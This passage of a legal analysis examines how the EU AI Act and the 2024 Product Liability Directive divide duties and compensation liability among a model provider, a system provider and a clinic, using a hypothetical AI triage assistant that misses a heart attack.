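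M also has nothing to shed in Weil's sense. The lead businesses he describes had once employed the people whose work they outsourced, which is why researchers could follow German jobs from one employer to another. M may never have sold a triage product. A better test would be how M chooses between selling medical products under its own name and licensing its model to firms like S. If M sold the safer products itself and left the most dangerous uses to licensees with few assets, that would look like avoidance, although M might also have left those uses to licensees because they know more about medicine.

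The evidence from oil and South Korea also suggests what might happen if M had to pay for S's accidents. M would probably take more care, but it would also have reason to build more products itself and to license its model to fewer small firms. Some of those firms might find it hard to switch because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, moving an application built around one model's peculiarities to another model can be expensive. Making M pay would therefore also hurt companies like S that had done nothing wrong, and clinics, which would have fewer products to choose from.

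The Korean law applied only to contract workers who shared a site with the manufacturer's own employees, where the manufacturer could see the machines and the people using them. A model running on M's computers is the nearest equivalent, though M can't see the emergency room. If S runs a downloaded copy, the Korean results are a poor guide to how M would respond to liability.

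## How does the EU AI Act divide duties between model providers, system providers and deployers?

The EU AI Act assigns safety duties to each role in the value chain, and regulators can fine a firm that breaches them. The Act doesn't give anyone a right to damages. The man whose heart attack the triage assistant missed could complain to a national authority and ask C to explain what part the assistant played in the decision to let him wait. But his claim for €500,000 would have to rest on other law.

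The Act still matters to a claim like his, because it determines which firm should have tested the assistant, kept its logs and documented its weaknesses. The EU amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment gave firms more time to comply with the rules for high-risk systems and spelled out what firms further up the supply chain owe to those further down.

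### Duties for the triage assistant

| Party | Main duties | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| M, model provider | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | 53 and 55 |
| S, system provider | Manage risks, use suitable data, document the assistant, make it keep logs, allow for human oversight, and ensure accuracy and security. Assess all this before sale and monitor the assistant afterwards | 16, and the requirements in 8 to 15 |
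| C, deployer | Follow S's instructions, have trained staff oversee the assistant, report problems and keep the logs for at least six months. In some cases, assess the effect on fundamental rights | 26 and 27 |

M must prepare two sets of documents, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. One is for regulators and covers matters such as how M trained the model. The other is for firms like S and covers what the model is meant to do, how to integrate it and what kind of data M used. The extra duties for the most powerful models concern "systemic risk", roughly harm on a European scale. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations. A tendency to miss heart attacks in one firm's triage product would probably not count as a systemic risk, so M has no specific duty to test for it.

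S's duties cover the assistant itself and apply because Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Before selling the assistant, S has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

S also initially decides whether its system is high-risk. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a provider may classify a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. (The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) S would find it hard to justify this exception by arguing that the nurse has the final say, because its ranking can leave a man with a heart attack in the waiting room. A national authority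 could overrule S.

C must also help its staff learn about AI, although since July the Act has stated that C doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. C must do the fundamental rights assessment if it is a public body or provides a public service. These duties fall on C rather than on the nurse personally.

Fines for breaching most of the duties in the table can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower figure for small ones. If M has a turnover of €10 billion, its maximum fine is €300 million. If S is a small firm with a turnover of €4 million, its maximum is €120,000, which is less than a quarter of the patient's loss.

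M also answers to a different regulator from S and C. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities would supervise the assistant and the clinic. A national authority that suspected a flaw in M's model could ask the AI Office to request M's documents on its behalf.

### When the duties begin

Model providers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. System providers and deployers already have to support their staff in learning about AI, but their duties under the high-risk rules haven't started yet. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 25, which governs how duties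 pass from one firm to another, starts on the same dates.

The triage assistant may belong to both groups, because EU law often treats software that informs medical decisions as a medical device. If it does, S follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, but the amendment doesn't specify which starting date applies. The earlier date is the safer assumption, since triage is on the Annex III list either way. The Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements for regulated products where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to decide which ones.

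Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) clarifies that the exemption also covers later copies. If S lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to any number of clinics without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

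This gives S a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even if a newer one would miss fewer heart attacks. But S may not be able to do so if the model runs on M's computers. If M replaces the model in 2028, the assistant's design could change significantly without any decision by S. If S had downloaded the weights, it could keep the old version indefinitely.

### How a firm becomes the provider

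The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, as the definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 25* show. S meets this definition from the start. Article 25 covers firms that step into the role later. In the amended text, available as the European Commission's *Article 25*, any one of three acts is enough:

1. putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market,
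2. making a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk, or
3. changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If C resells S's assistant to neighbouring clinics as "C Triage", C becomes the provider, even if it changed only the name. C and S can agree by contract that S keeps the provider's duties, but Article 25 mentions this option only for relabelling.

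A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that analyses videos of the candidates. These changes probably make the retailer the provider. It's much less clear whether the retailer becomes the provider if it only retrains the software on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist on a settings screen that the vendor supplied.

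C would face the same uncertainty if it changed a setting that controls how many patients the assistant ranks as urgent. C would have added no data or code, but more patients with heart attacks might be left in the waiting room. If S's assessment covered a range of settings, choosing one within that range wouldn't make C the provider. The fewer changes S plans for, the more of C's changes count as unplanned and could pass S's duties to C.

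The rule about changes of purpose matters most for general-purpose systems such as chatbots. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company builds a recruiting tool on a general chat system by sending it a job description and a batch of CVs and asking for a ranked shortlist. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't modified the technology. But Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether a company has changed the system's purpose if it gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in the personnel department use it to compare candidates.

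Nurses could do much the same at C. If C licenses a chatbot for office work and a few nurses start pasting in patients' symptoms, a strict reading would make C the provider of a triage system. C would then need a conformity assessment for software it can't inspect. On a lenient reading, nobody would have a provider's duties for a chatbot that was ranking emergency patients. Software agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make this harder still, because an agent may start doing a high-risk task without anyone deciding that it should.

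Harm can also arise when nobody has made a substantial modification. Schnurr describes a hospital with systems from several vendors. One system estimates how risky surgery would be for each patient, and another uses those estimates to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on more recent patients, as planned from the start. The estimates become more accurate for elderly people, but a given estimate no longer indicates the same risk as it did when the second vendor tested its alarms, and the alarms may get worse. Neither vendor has to repeat its conformity assessment. The second vendor must monitor its product after sale and might eventually find the problem, but perhaps only after the alarms have missed some patients.

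Schnurr doesn't want every update to trigger a new assessment, because that would discourage firms from improving their systems. He suggests that regulators consider periodically checking whether many small changes have added up to a substantial one. Such checks might catch gradual changes to the triage assistant, but not the hospital's problem, which came from a single update to somebody else's product.

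### What the original provider still owes

When another firm becomes the provider, the original provider loses that role for that particular system. If C retrains the assistant in a way S hadn't planned, C takes over the provider's duties for its own version, while S keeps them for the versions it sells to other clinics.

S still has to cooperate with C. The Act required this from the beginning, but in general terms. Since the amendment, Article 25 has listed what S must provide where it is relevant:

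- enough technical documentation for C to judge whether the system complies,
- the limitations and failure modes that S knows about, and
- targeted access to the system for testing and validation.

If S's tests had shown that the assistant missed heart attacks that occur without chest pain, S would have to tell C. But S has to disclose only what it knows and doesn't have to look for new failures on C's behalf. A firm that tested less therefore has less to disclose, at least if its testing met the requirements that applied to it.

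C doesn't seem to have any direct duty to tell S about the retraining. Schnurr points out that a provider with many customers may find it difficult or impossible to see what they have all done with its system. S could keep sending C updates that it had tested only with the original version.

The duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. A firm that sells a general chatbot could use this exception, but S couldn't, because it sold its assistant as a triage system from the start.

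### Written agreements with suppliers

M supplies a model and S turns it into a system, so M usually isn't the original provider of a system that S takes over. Article 25(4) covers this relationship. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

The amended paragraph explicitly mentions AI models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that European Parliament officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and penalise breaches. The final text includes both changes. Regulators will be able to fine "providers and operators" that breach their duties to cooperate or to make a written agreement. They will be able to fine M, because the Act's definition of a provider covers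 firms that develop models, but they may not be able to fine a company that only sells data.

The paragraph lets the parties decide how much M helps S. S might ask M to warn it before replacing the model, or to share the model's results on medical tests. The law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to settle matters such as logging, audits and model updates in their contracts. M is likely to have more bargaining power than S in these negotiations. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for such contracts.

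S may not have a contract with M, because many firms buy access to models through a cloud company that offers models from several developers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two ways of getting the information to S. S could make a separate agreement with every supplier, including M, as the wording of Article 25 suggests. Or S could deal only with the cloud company, which would collect what it needed from M and pass it on.

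Schnurr prefers the second arrangement because S may not know who all its suppliers are, and M may not know that anyone is using its model for triage. He proposes that the duty bind only suppliers that contract directly with the high-risk provider concerning the system in question. This would be easier to apply but, as Schnurr largely acknowledges, Article 25 hardly deals with what M would owe the cloud company. M's separate duty under Article 53 to inform firms that build on its model would fill part of the gap. That information is general, though, and S might need to know how the model handles jaw pain.

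Schnurr thinks a supplier should have to answer a request only if the provider needs the information to meet a specific obligation. On this view, the more a component influences the system's risks, the more the provider may ask about it, so S could ask a lot about M's model but very little about the software that displays the date. If information is too sensitive to give to S, Schnurr suggests that M could show it to a regulator or a trusted third party instead, although Article 25 doesn't currently provide a separate legal basis for doing so.

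Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need a written agreement, but this exemption excludes general-purpose models. If M publishes its weights under such a licence without making money from the model, and the model poses no systemic risk, Article 53 doesn't require M to prepare documentation for S. Article 25 still requires M to have a written agreement with S, even though M may never have heard of S. Schnurr's proposal would usually release M here too, because downloading a file doesn't create a contract about a triage system. Another solution might be to attach a standard statement of limitations and test results to the licence.

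### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider

S, already the provider of the assistant, may want to fine-tune M's model by training it further on hospital records. Doing so might also make S the provider of a new model, with duties like M's.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies a model becomes a model provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and it expects few current modifications to reach that level.

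An invented example shows how high this threshold is. A common rule of thumb for the amount of computation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that make up the model and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. Suppose M's model has 100 billion parameters and M trained it on 50 trillion tokens. That took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold is 10²⁵. S fine-tunes the model on two million clinical notes of 500 tokens each, or a billion tokens in total. This takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one 17,000th of the threshold. To become a model provider, S would have to train the model on about 17 trillion tokens.

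If S doesn't know how much compute M used and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. S would be far below both. Even if S crossed the threshold, the Commission would expect it to document only its own changes and the new training data. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

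The amount of compute used to modify a model can be a poor guide to the modification's effect. If a few thousand of S's notes wrongly labelled jaw pain as harmless, fine-tuning on them might make the model worse at recognising heart attacks while using very little compute. S must make sure that the finished triage assistant is accurate anyway, which limits the problem there. The problem is greater if S passes its fine-tuned model to other software firms. Article 53 would not require S to document its changes, and those firms would depend on written agreements with S, which the Act requires only for high-risk systems.

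The threshold also does not affect whether C becomes the provider of the assistant. C could make a substantial modification even by retraining S's product overnight on a single computer.

### The ban on non-consensual intimate images

The amendment uses a different method in a new Article 5 ban, which starts on 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent.

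Suppose a company sells a photo-editing app built on an image model. The company breaches the ban if it intends the app for making such images. It also breaches the ban if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the app's design, without significant alteration, and the company hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. An advertising agency that uses the app breaches the ban only if its purpose is to make such images. If the agency innocently requests a beach photo and gets a nude picture of a real person, it hasn't breached the ban, but the company may have.

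The measures expected of a provider depend partly on how much control it keeps over the system. The recitals, which explain the amendment, mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. Providers that keep "effective control", for instance by running the system on a website, may also have to watch for misuse. When people get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective steps that are reasonable given how it released the system.

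The ban resembles the due-care rule in the earlier example of M and C, where each firm is responsible for its own failure to take a precaution. A provider and an agency can both be in breach, because the agency's bad purpose doesn't excuse a provider that had no safeguards. Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover for a large company.

The ban applies to AI systems, so a firm that supplies only the image model, without its own app or website, seems to fall outside it, even though that firm is best able to train the model to refuse. The Act also doesn't treat a private person at home as a deployer, so someone who makes such an image of a neighbour for his own use has to answer under national law, including criminal law, rather than under the Act.

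### Do the duties follow control?

The tests in labour and franchise law measure how much control one firm has over another's work. Under Article 25, the provider's duties instead depend on who performed an act such as relabelling or retraining, which will often be the firm with the most control. S chose triage as the assistant's purpose, wrote its instructions and decided how much of each note to send to the model. If S's software cuts off the sentence about jaw pain, S is both the provider under the Act and the firm that a court would hold responsible under the instrumentality test.

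In other situations, the duties and the control belong to different firms.

| Situation | Who has the provider's duties | Who can best correct the fault |
|---|---|---|
| C resells S's assistant under its own name | C, unless a contract leaves them with S | S |
| C retrains the assistant in a way S did not plan | C | C for the retraining, S for the rest |
| M replaces the model it runs for S | Normally S | M |
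| M's filter changes the assistant's rankings | S | M |
| Nurses use a general chatbot for triage | Perhaps C, perhaps nobody | The chatbot's provider, or C by stopping the practice |

Relabelling is the clearest case of a duty that depends on whose name is on the system. Once C puts its name on S's system, C has to show that "C Triage" is accurate, although only S knows how it works. This makes some sense, because buyers rely on the name they see, as customers rely on a restaurant brand. But under apparent agency the brand's owner can be liable alongside the firm that did the work, whereas under Article 25 S stops being the provider of that system and only has to help C.

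M's filter shows the clearest contrast with franchise law. A court following *Kerl* would probably hold M liable for S's carelessness if a filter that only M can adjust had downgraded the heart attack. Under the AI Act, S is responsible for the accuracy of rankings that M can change. S can ask M for test results, but if M's answers are unsatisfactory, S's main remedy is to find another model. Apart from the open-source exemption, Article 25 applies in the same way whether M runs the model on its own computers or S has downloaded it.

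A literal reading might put more responsibility on M. Any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and M is a third party in relation to S's assistant. If M replaced the model without warning and the assistant began to miss heart attacks, S could argue that M had modified the assistant and was now its provider. M would reply that it had only changed its own model. S's argument would place the duty on the company that controlled the change, but it would also make M the provider of a triage system it might not know about. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on Article 25 in June 2026 and could usefully settle the point there.

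Labour law also differs in that a staffing agency remains an employer when its client becomes a joint employer, whereas S stops being the provider when C becomes one. The provider's duties could therefore move from a software firm with engineers to a clinic that has no engineers.

### Is the opt-out like a franchisor's disclaimer?

A firm that sells a general-purpose system can state in its terms that customers must not turn it into a high-risk one. If a customer does so anyway, the firm doesn't have to provide documentation, information about known failure modes or test access. Such clauses are a standard way for a firm to limit its responsibility for what a business partner does. Domino's, for example, stated in its contracts that it had no right or duty to direct its franchisees' staff.

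The opt-out clause is narrower than a franchisor's disclaimer. It removes only the firm's duty to help the customer, who became the provider by changing the system's purpose and would have done so without the clause. It doesn't affect the firm's duties as a model provider or its liability to an injured person under other law.

The opt-out is, however, harder to challenge than a franchisor's disclaimer, which a court can disregard if the franchisor in fact ran the relevant part of the business. Article 25 has no exception for a firm that forbids high-risk uses in its terms while knowingly profiting from them. Suppose M sells a general chatbot system under terms that rule out high-risk uses, and M's sales staff help S adapt it for triage. On a literal reading, M owes S no documentation.

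Schnurr argues against this result when discussing suppliers' duties. He thinks suppliers should be free to exclude high-risk uses, but that "superficial declarations" shouldn't release a supplier that marketed its product for such uses or knowingly accepted one. This condition is sensible, and there is no good reason to apply it to component suppliers but not to original providers. It would also need to cover wilful ignorance, since M could otherwise keep the benefit of the clause by never asking what its customers do.

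Sincere opt-outs can make people safer. If M doesn't want hospitals to rely on its chatbot, says so prominently and blocks requests to rank patients, S will find it hard to complete a conformity assessment and will probably choose another supplier. It remains unclear whether M must back its clause with technical measures such as blocking. Without them, the clause does little to protect patients whose nurses have never read it, and C loses its right to learn about the chatbot's failures when that information would be especially useful.

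How M labels its product may also matter. The opt-out applies to AI systems, but the paragraph on written agreements, which covers models, has no opt-out. M therefore has an incentive to describe its product as a system that must not be used for triage, rather than as a model. Schnurr notes that the relationship between the two paragraphs is unclear, and that a firm that has validly opted out of one might still have duties under the other.

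A model provider can make a similar declaration about the whole EU market. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the provider keeps its duties for the model when another company builds it into a product for the EU, unless the provider has explicitly excluded distribution there. A provider that makes this exclusion at least gives up its European customers, if it follows through.

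### The case for clear roles

When the Commission published its guidelines on models, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that legal certainty would help firms to innovate "with confidence", as quoted in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Certainty also matters because somebody has to carry out the conformity assessment before the first sale, whereas a court can decide after an accident whether M controlled the filter. If S needed a lawsuit to find out whether it was the provider, the assessment might never happen. Checking whose name is on a product is also much easier than applying the factors for joint employment.

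Uncertainty can also reduce the supply of useful products. Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk customers if they can't tell how much information they will have to share, and says this would be particularly harmful in fields such as medical treatment. If its supplier refused, S might have to build its assistant on a worse model.

The roles are clear for a simple chain like M, S and C, but much less clear in other cases. CERRE (2025) found that the Act barely addresses the cloud platforms that host large numbers of models, and that autonomous agents don't fit neatly into its categories. A hospital that changes a setting, retrains a product or lets its staff use a chatbot can't be sure of its role either. In these cases, the Act has some of the unpredictability of a control test, even though it doesn't test for control directly.

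Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, analyses the value chain using four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. They would support holding M responsible for its filter, because M runs it, can test it and earns money from the service. They would be difficult to use as the only rule, because they can point to different parties. For example, when C resells S's assistant, C benefits from the sale, but S has the capability to repair the product.

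The need for certainty explains why one firm should be responsible for the conformity assessment, but not why the original provider should stop being a provider altogether when another firm becomes one. S could remain responsible for the parts of "C Triage" that it still maintains, and M for any filter it runs. Each firm knows which parts it operates, so neither would need a lawsuit to establish its responsibilities.

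## From whom can an injured person claim compensation in the EU?

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 directive on defective products from 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI systems. Under the new rules, the man whose heart attack the triage assistant missed may be able to claim his €500,000 from S, and in some cases from M, even if neither firm was careless. Article 10(1) requires him to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

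Governments have to write a directive into national law, so the patient would sue under a national statute. Article 3 generally forbids governments to make that statute stricter or more lenient than the Directive.

### Software and models as products

Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and a provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. S is therefore the manufacturer of the triage assistant.

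M's model is very probably a component, although the Directive doesn't mention general-purpose models. Article 4(4) defines a component as any tangible or intangible item that is part of a product or connected with it. The definition also covers a "related service", a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions. M's model should meet this definition whether S downloads the weights or sends requests to M's computers.

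S and M might argue that a wrong ranking is merely wrong information, because the recitals exclude information such as the contents of an e-book. This argument looks weak for the assistant, because the ranking doesn't exist until the software runs, and under the recitals software can cause damage "through its execution". The argument would be stronger for an app that displays a faulty page from a medical textbook.

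### Who can be liable

| Party | When it can be liable | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, such as S | Its product was defective | Article 8(1)(a) |
| Component maker, such as M | Its component was defective and made the product defective | Article 8(1)(b) |
| Importer or authorised representative | The maker of the product or component is outside the EU | Article 8(1)(c) |
| Fulfilment service provider, which stores or ships goods for others | The maker is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there | Article 8(1)(c) |
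| Firm that substantially modifies a product | It did so outside the manufacturer's control and then supplied the product or put it into service | Article 8(2) |
| Distributor | It fails for a month to name a liable firm in the EU or its own supplier | Article 8(3) |
| Online marketplace | As for a distributor, if consumers would think that it was the seller or controlled the seller | Article 8(4) |

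The importer and the other substitutes can be held liable so that the patient has somebody to sue in the EU. This arrangement suits physical goods better than online services. If S is a Californian firm that sells access directly to C, there may be no importer and there is certainly no warehouse. Unless S has appointed an authorised representative, the patient may have to sue S abroad.

Under Article 4(10)(b), a firm also counts as a manufacturer if it presents itself as the maker of a product by putting its name on it. The recitals extend this to a firm that lets somebody else use its name. If an app is called "M Health", M could therefore be liable as the manufacturer of the whole app. The injured person wouldn't have to show that she had relied on the name, although she would under apparent agency. "Powered by M" probably isn't enough, because it presents M as the maker of only a part.

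### What makes the assistant defective

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts ask what the public at large may expect, given the product's purpose, presentation and foreseeable use.

No method of triage catches every heart attack, so one miss doesn't prove a defect. Suppose experienced nurses wrongly rank 5 in 100 heart attacks as non-urgent, and the assistant wrongly ranks only 3. S would argue that its product is safer than what it replaced. The patient might reply that the assistant misses most heart attacks without chest pain, which nurses usually catch. The Directive doesn't specify which comparison a court should use. Article 7(3) only prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists.

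Other provisions favour the patient. Under Article 7(2)(i), courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The recitals' example is a smoke alarm, and a triage tool is arguably similar. S can't make a defective assistant safe by adding a notice that nurses must check every ranking. Foreseeable use includes predictable lapses of concentration, so S can't easily excuse a wrong ranking by arguing that a tired nurse accepted it.

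The Directive also deals with products that change after sale. Article 7(2)(c) covers the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can normally escape liability under Article 11(1)(c) by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from one of the following and the matter is within the manufacturer's control:

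- a related service,
- software, including updates,
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, or
- a substantial modification.

Article 4(5) defines "control" unusually broadly. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it merely consents to somebody else supplying a component or an update. S will usually have consented to model updates in its contract. If so, S is liable for the resulting harm when M replaces the model overnight and the new version misses more heart attacks, even if S had no practical way to refuse the update.

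The Directive doesn't oblige S to issue updates. But if S could have corrected a dangerous flaw but didn't, it can't defend itself by pointing out that the assistant was safe when C bought it. S has a stronger defence if it supplied the correction and C failed to install it.

### Evidence and presumptions

The patient doesn't have M's test results or S's instructions to the model. Under Article 9, once he has presented enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

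These rules cover only the parties to the lawsuit. If the patient sues only S, national procedure determines whether he can get documents from M, so he has a reason to sue both. S and M can also ask for evidence that the patient holds.

Article 10 then lets a court presume some of what he has to prove.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective | Article 10(2)(a) |
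| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | Article 10(2)(b) |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage | The product was defective | Article 10(2)(c) |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect | The defect caused the damage | Article 10(3) |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Article 10(4) |

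The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one will probably matter most for AI. The recitals list machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and the patient can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the assistant works. But he still has to show that a defect was likely. The presumption helps him most in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability, and less where claimants already had to prove only that their case was more likely than not.

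The presumption about safety rules links the Directive to the AI Act. If S's assistant lacked the logging the Act required, the patient could use that failure to establish a defect. But the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, he would have to find a breach of another safety rule, such as one for medical devices. M's current duties under the Act are mostly about documentation and are less likely to help him.

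Under strict liability, the patient also doesn't have to prove that M's failure to test caused his injury, the requirement that defeated his claim in the earlier example. The Directive requires him to connect the injury to the defect, whether or not more testing would have removed the defect. He may still face the argument that faster treatment wouldn't have saved his heart.

### The patient's claim against M

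Whether M is liable alongside S depends on what went wrong. In each of these cases, the assistant as a whole was defective.

| What went wrong | S | M |
|---|---|---|
| M's model regularly misses heart attacks without chest pain | Liable | Liable if the model was defective for this kind of use |
| S's software cut off the sentence about jaw pain | Liable | Not liable, because the model was sound |
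| M's filter wrongly changed an urgent ranking to non-urgent | Liable | Liable if the filter was defective |
| M's model declined to answer, and S's screen showed "non-urgent" | Liable | Probably not liable, because S's design caused the defect |
| M replaced a sound model with a defective one | Liable | Liable |

M's best argument is that its model wasn't defective. A general-purpose model that is mediocre at cardiology may be safe for drafting letters, and M could say that nobody was entitled to expect more. That argument would be hard to defend if M advertised the model to hospitals or helped S adapt it. It would be easier to defend if M's terms prohibited medical use, but a court would also consider what use M could reasonably foresee. The prohibition might help M little if M knew that dozens of customers were ignoring it. M's terms therefore protect it less securely here than under the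 opt-out in Article 25 of the AI Act.

M can also rely on Article 11(1)(f), which exempts a component maker from liability if the defect was due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. It resolves the refused-answer case, which the instrumentality test from franchise law could not.

The other defences depend partly on how M supplies the model. Under Article 11(1)(e), M isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible to anyone, so M's own ignorance is irrelevant. If M runs the model itself, the relevant period lasts as long as M keeps control. So if M releases the model in January, researchers publish the weakness in March and the patient comes to the clinic in June, M can't rely on what anyone knew in January.

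If S downloaded the weights, M would argue that it lost control when S copied the file. The definition of control makes this less certain, since M may still be able to publish a corrected version. But S might never install it, and the recitals exclude liability for missing security updates when installation is beyond the manufacturer's control. It would be reasonable to apply the same exclusion to any correction that M published and S ignored. In any case, M remains responsible for a flaw that was in the weights at release, unless another defence applies.

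### Liability without control over S

Article 8(1)(b) applies only if M's component became part of the assistant "within the manufacturer's control". The manufacturer in this phrase is S, the maker of the finished product. S meets the condition by choosing to build on M's model, so the patient doesn't need to prove that M controlled S.

This is the main difference from joint employment, where a worker has to prove how much control one firm had over another's staff. The patient can ignore the relationship between M and S and focus on whether M's model was defective. M also can't escape liability by staying out of S's affairs or by disclaiming any power over S in a contract. But the worker doesn't have to show that the joint employer caused the loss, whereas M owes the patient nothing for an accident that S caused by shortening the nurse's notes.

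The Directive also gives M less reason to avoid safety work. Running the €500 filter from the earlier example wouldn't make M liable for all of S's accidents, because a filter that catches one dangerous ranking in five isn't defective merely for missing the other four. Monitoring S doesn't add to M's liability either. M still has some incentive to give up control, because it is liable for later defects as long as it can update the model. It could limit that risk by publishing the weights and leaving S to manage them, but then it couldn't correct mistakes for all its customers at once.

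### How the firms divide the loss

If S and M are both liable, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable, so the patient can claim the whole loss from either. Article 14 lets the firm that paid seek a contribution from the other, but national law determines their shares. Suppose a court assigns €350,000 of the loss to S and €150,000 to M. If M pays the patient the full €500,000 and S has only €100,000 left, M bears €400,000. M therefore has a reason to check that its customers are insured, much as Arby's required its franchisee to have insurance.

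The patient has no such protection when only S's part of the assistant was defective. If S has only €100,000, the patient can recover no more than that under the Directive. Article 8(5) allows countries to set up compensation funds for such cases but doesn't require them to.

Under Article 15, S and M can't limit their liability to the patient by contract, and governments can't cap it by law. The article doesn't stop the two firms from agreeing on caps between themselves.

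Article 12(2) covers one such agreement, in which a manufacturer waives recourse against a small company whose software it builds into its product. The supplier must have been a small enterprise when it put the software on the market, counting its partner and linked companies, so a subsidiary of a large laboratory wouldn't qualify. Suppose M is a start-up and S, a large software company, has waived recourse against it. If the patient sues S, S pays €500,000 and can't recover M's €150,000 share. If he sues M, M must pay him in full, because the waiver binds only S. M could then seek S's €350,000 share, but the Directive doesn't make clear whether M could also pass on its own.

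Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, reported in August that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered the rule unnecessary because contract law already allowed such agreements.

S can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the nurse, because under Article 13(1) another party's contribution to the accident doesn't lower the manufacturer's liability. Under Article 13(2), only the fault of the patient or someone he is responsible for can lower it, for example if he carelessly told the nurse that his pain had gone. S may be able to recover part of the money from C, but only if national law provides for it, because the Directive's own rule on recourse covers only firms liable under Article 8.

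### Why C answers under national fault law

C buys the assistant and treats patients with its help. It doesn't make, import or sell software, and the Directive doesn't cover services as such. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives a similar example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT doesn't make her a manufacturer, but she remains liable under existing rules for mistakes in her letters.

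Article 2(4)(b) leaves those existing rules in place. The patient can sue C for careless treatment, or for breach of contract if he has a contract with the clinic. In Germany, strict product liability operates alongside fault-based liability under section 823(1) of the civil code, as the product-safety firm IBF Solutions notes. That section covers careless injury to another person's body or health. C might be at fault because it kept using the assistant after several near misses. The nurse might be at fault because she trusted the screen even though the patient was grey and sweating.

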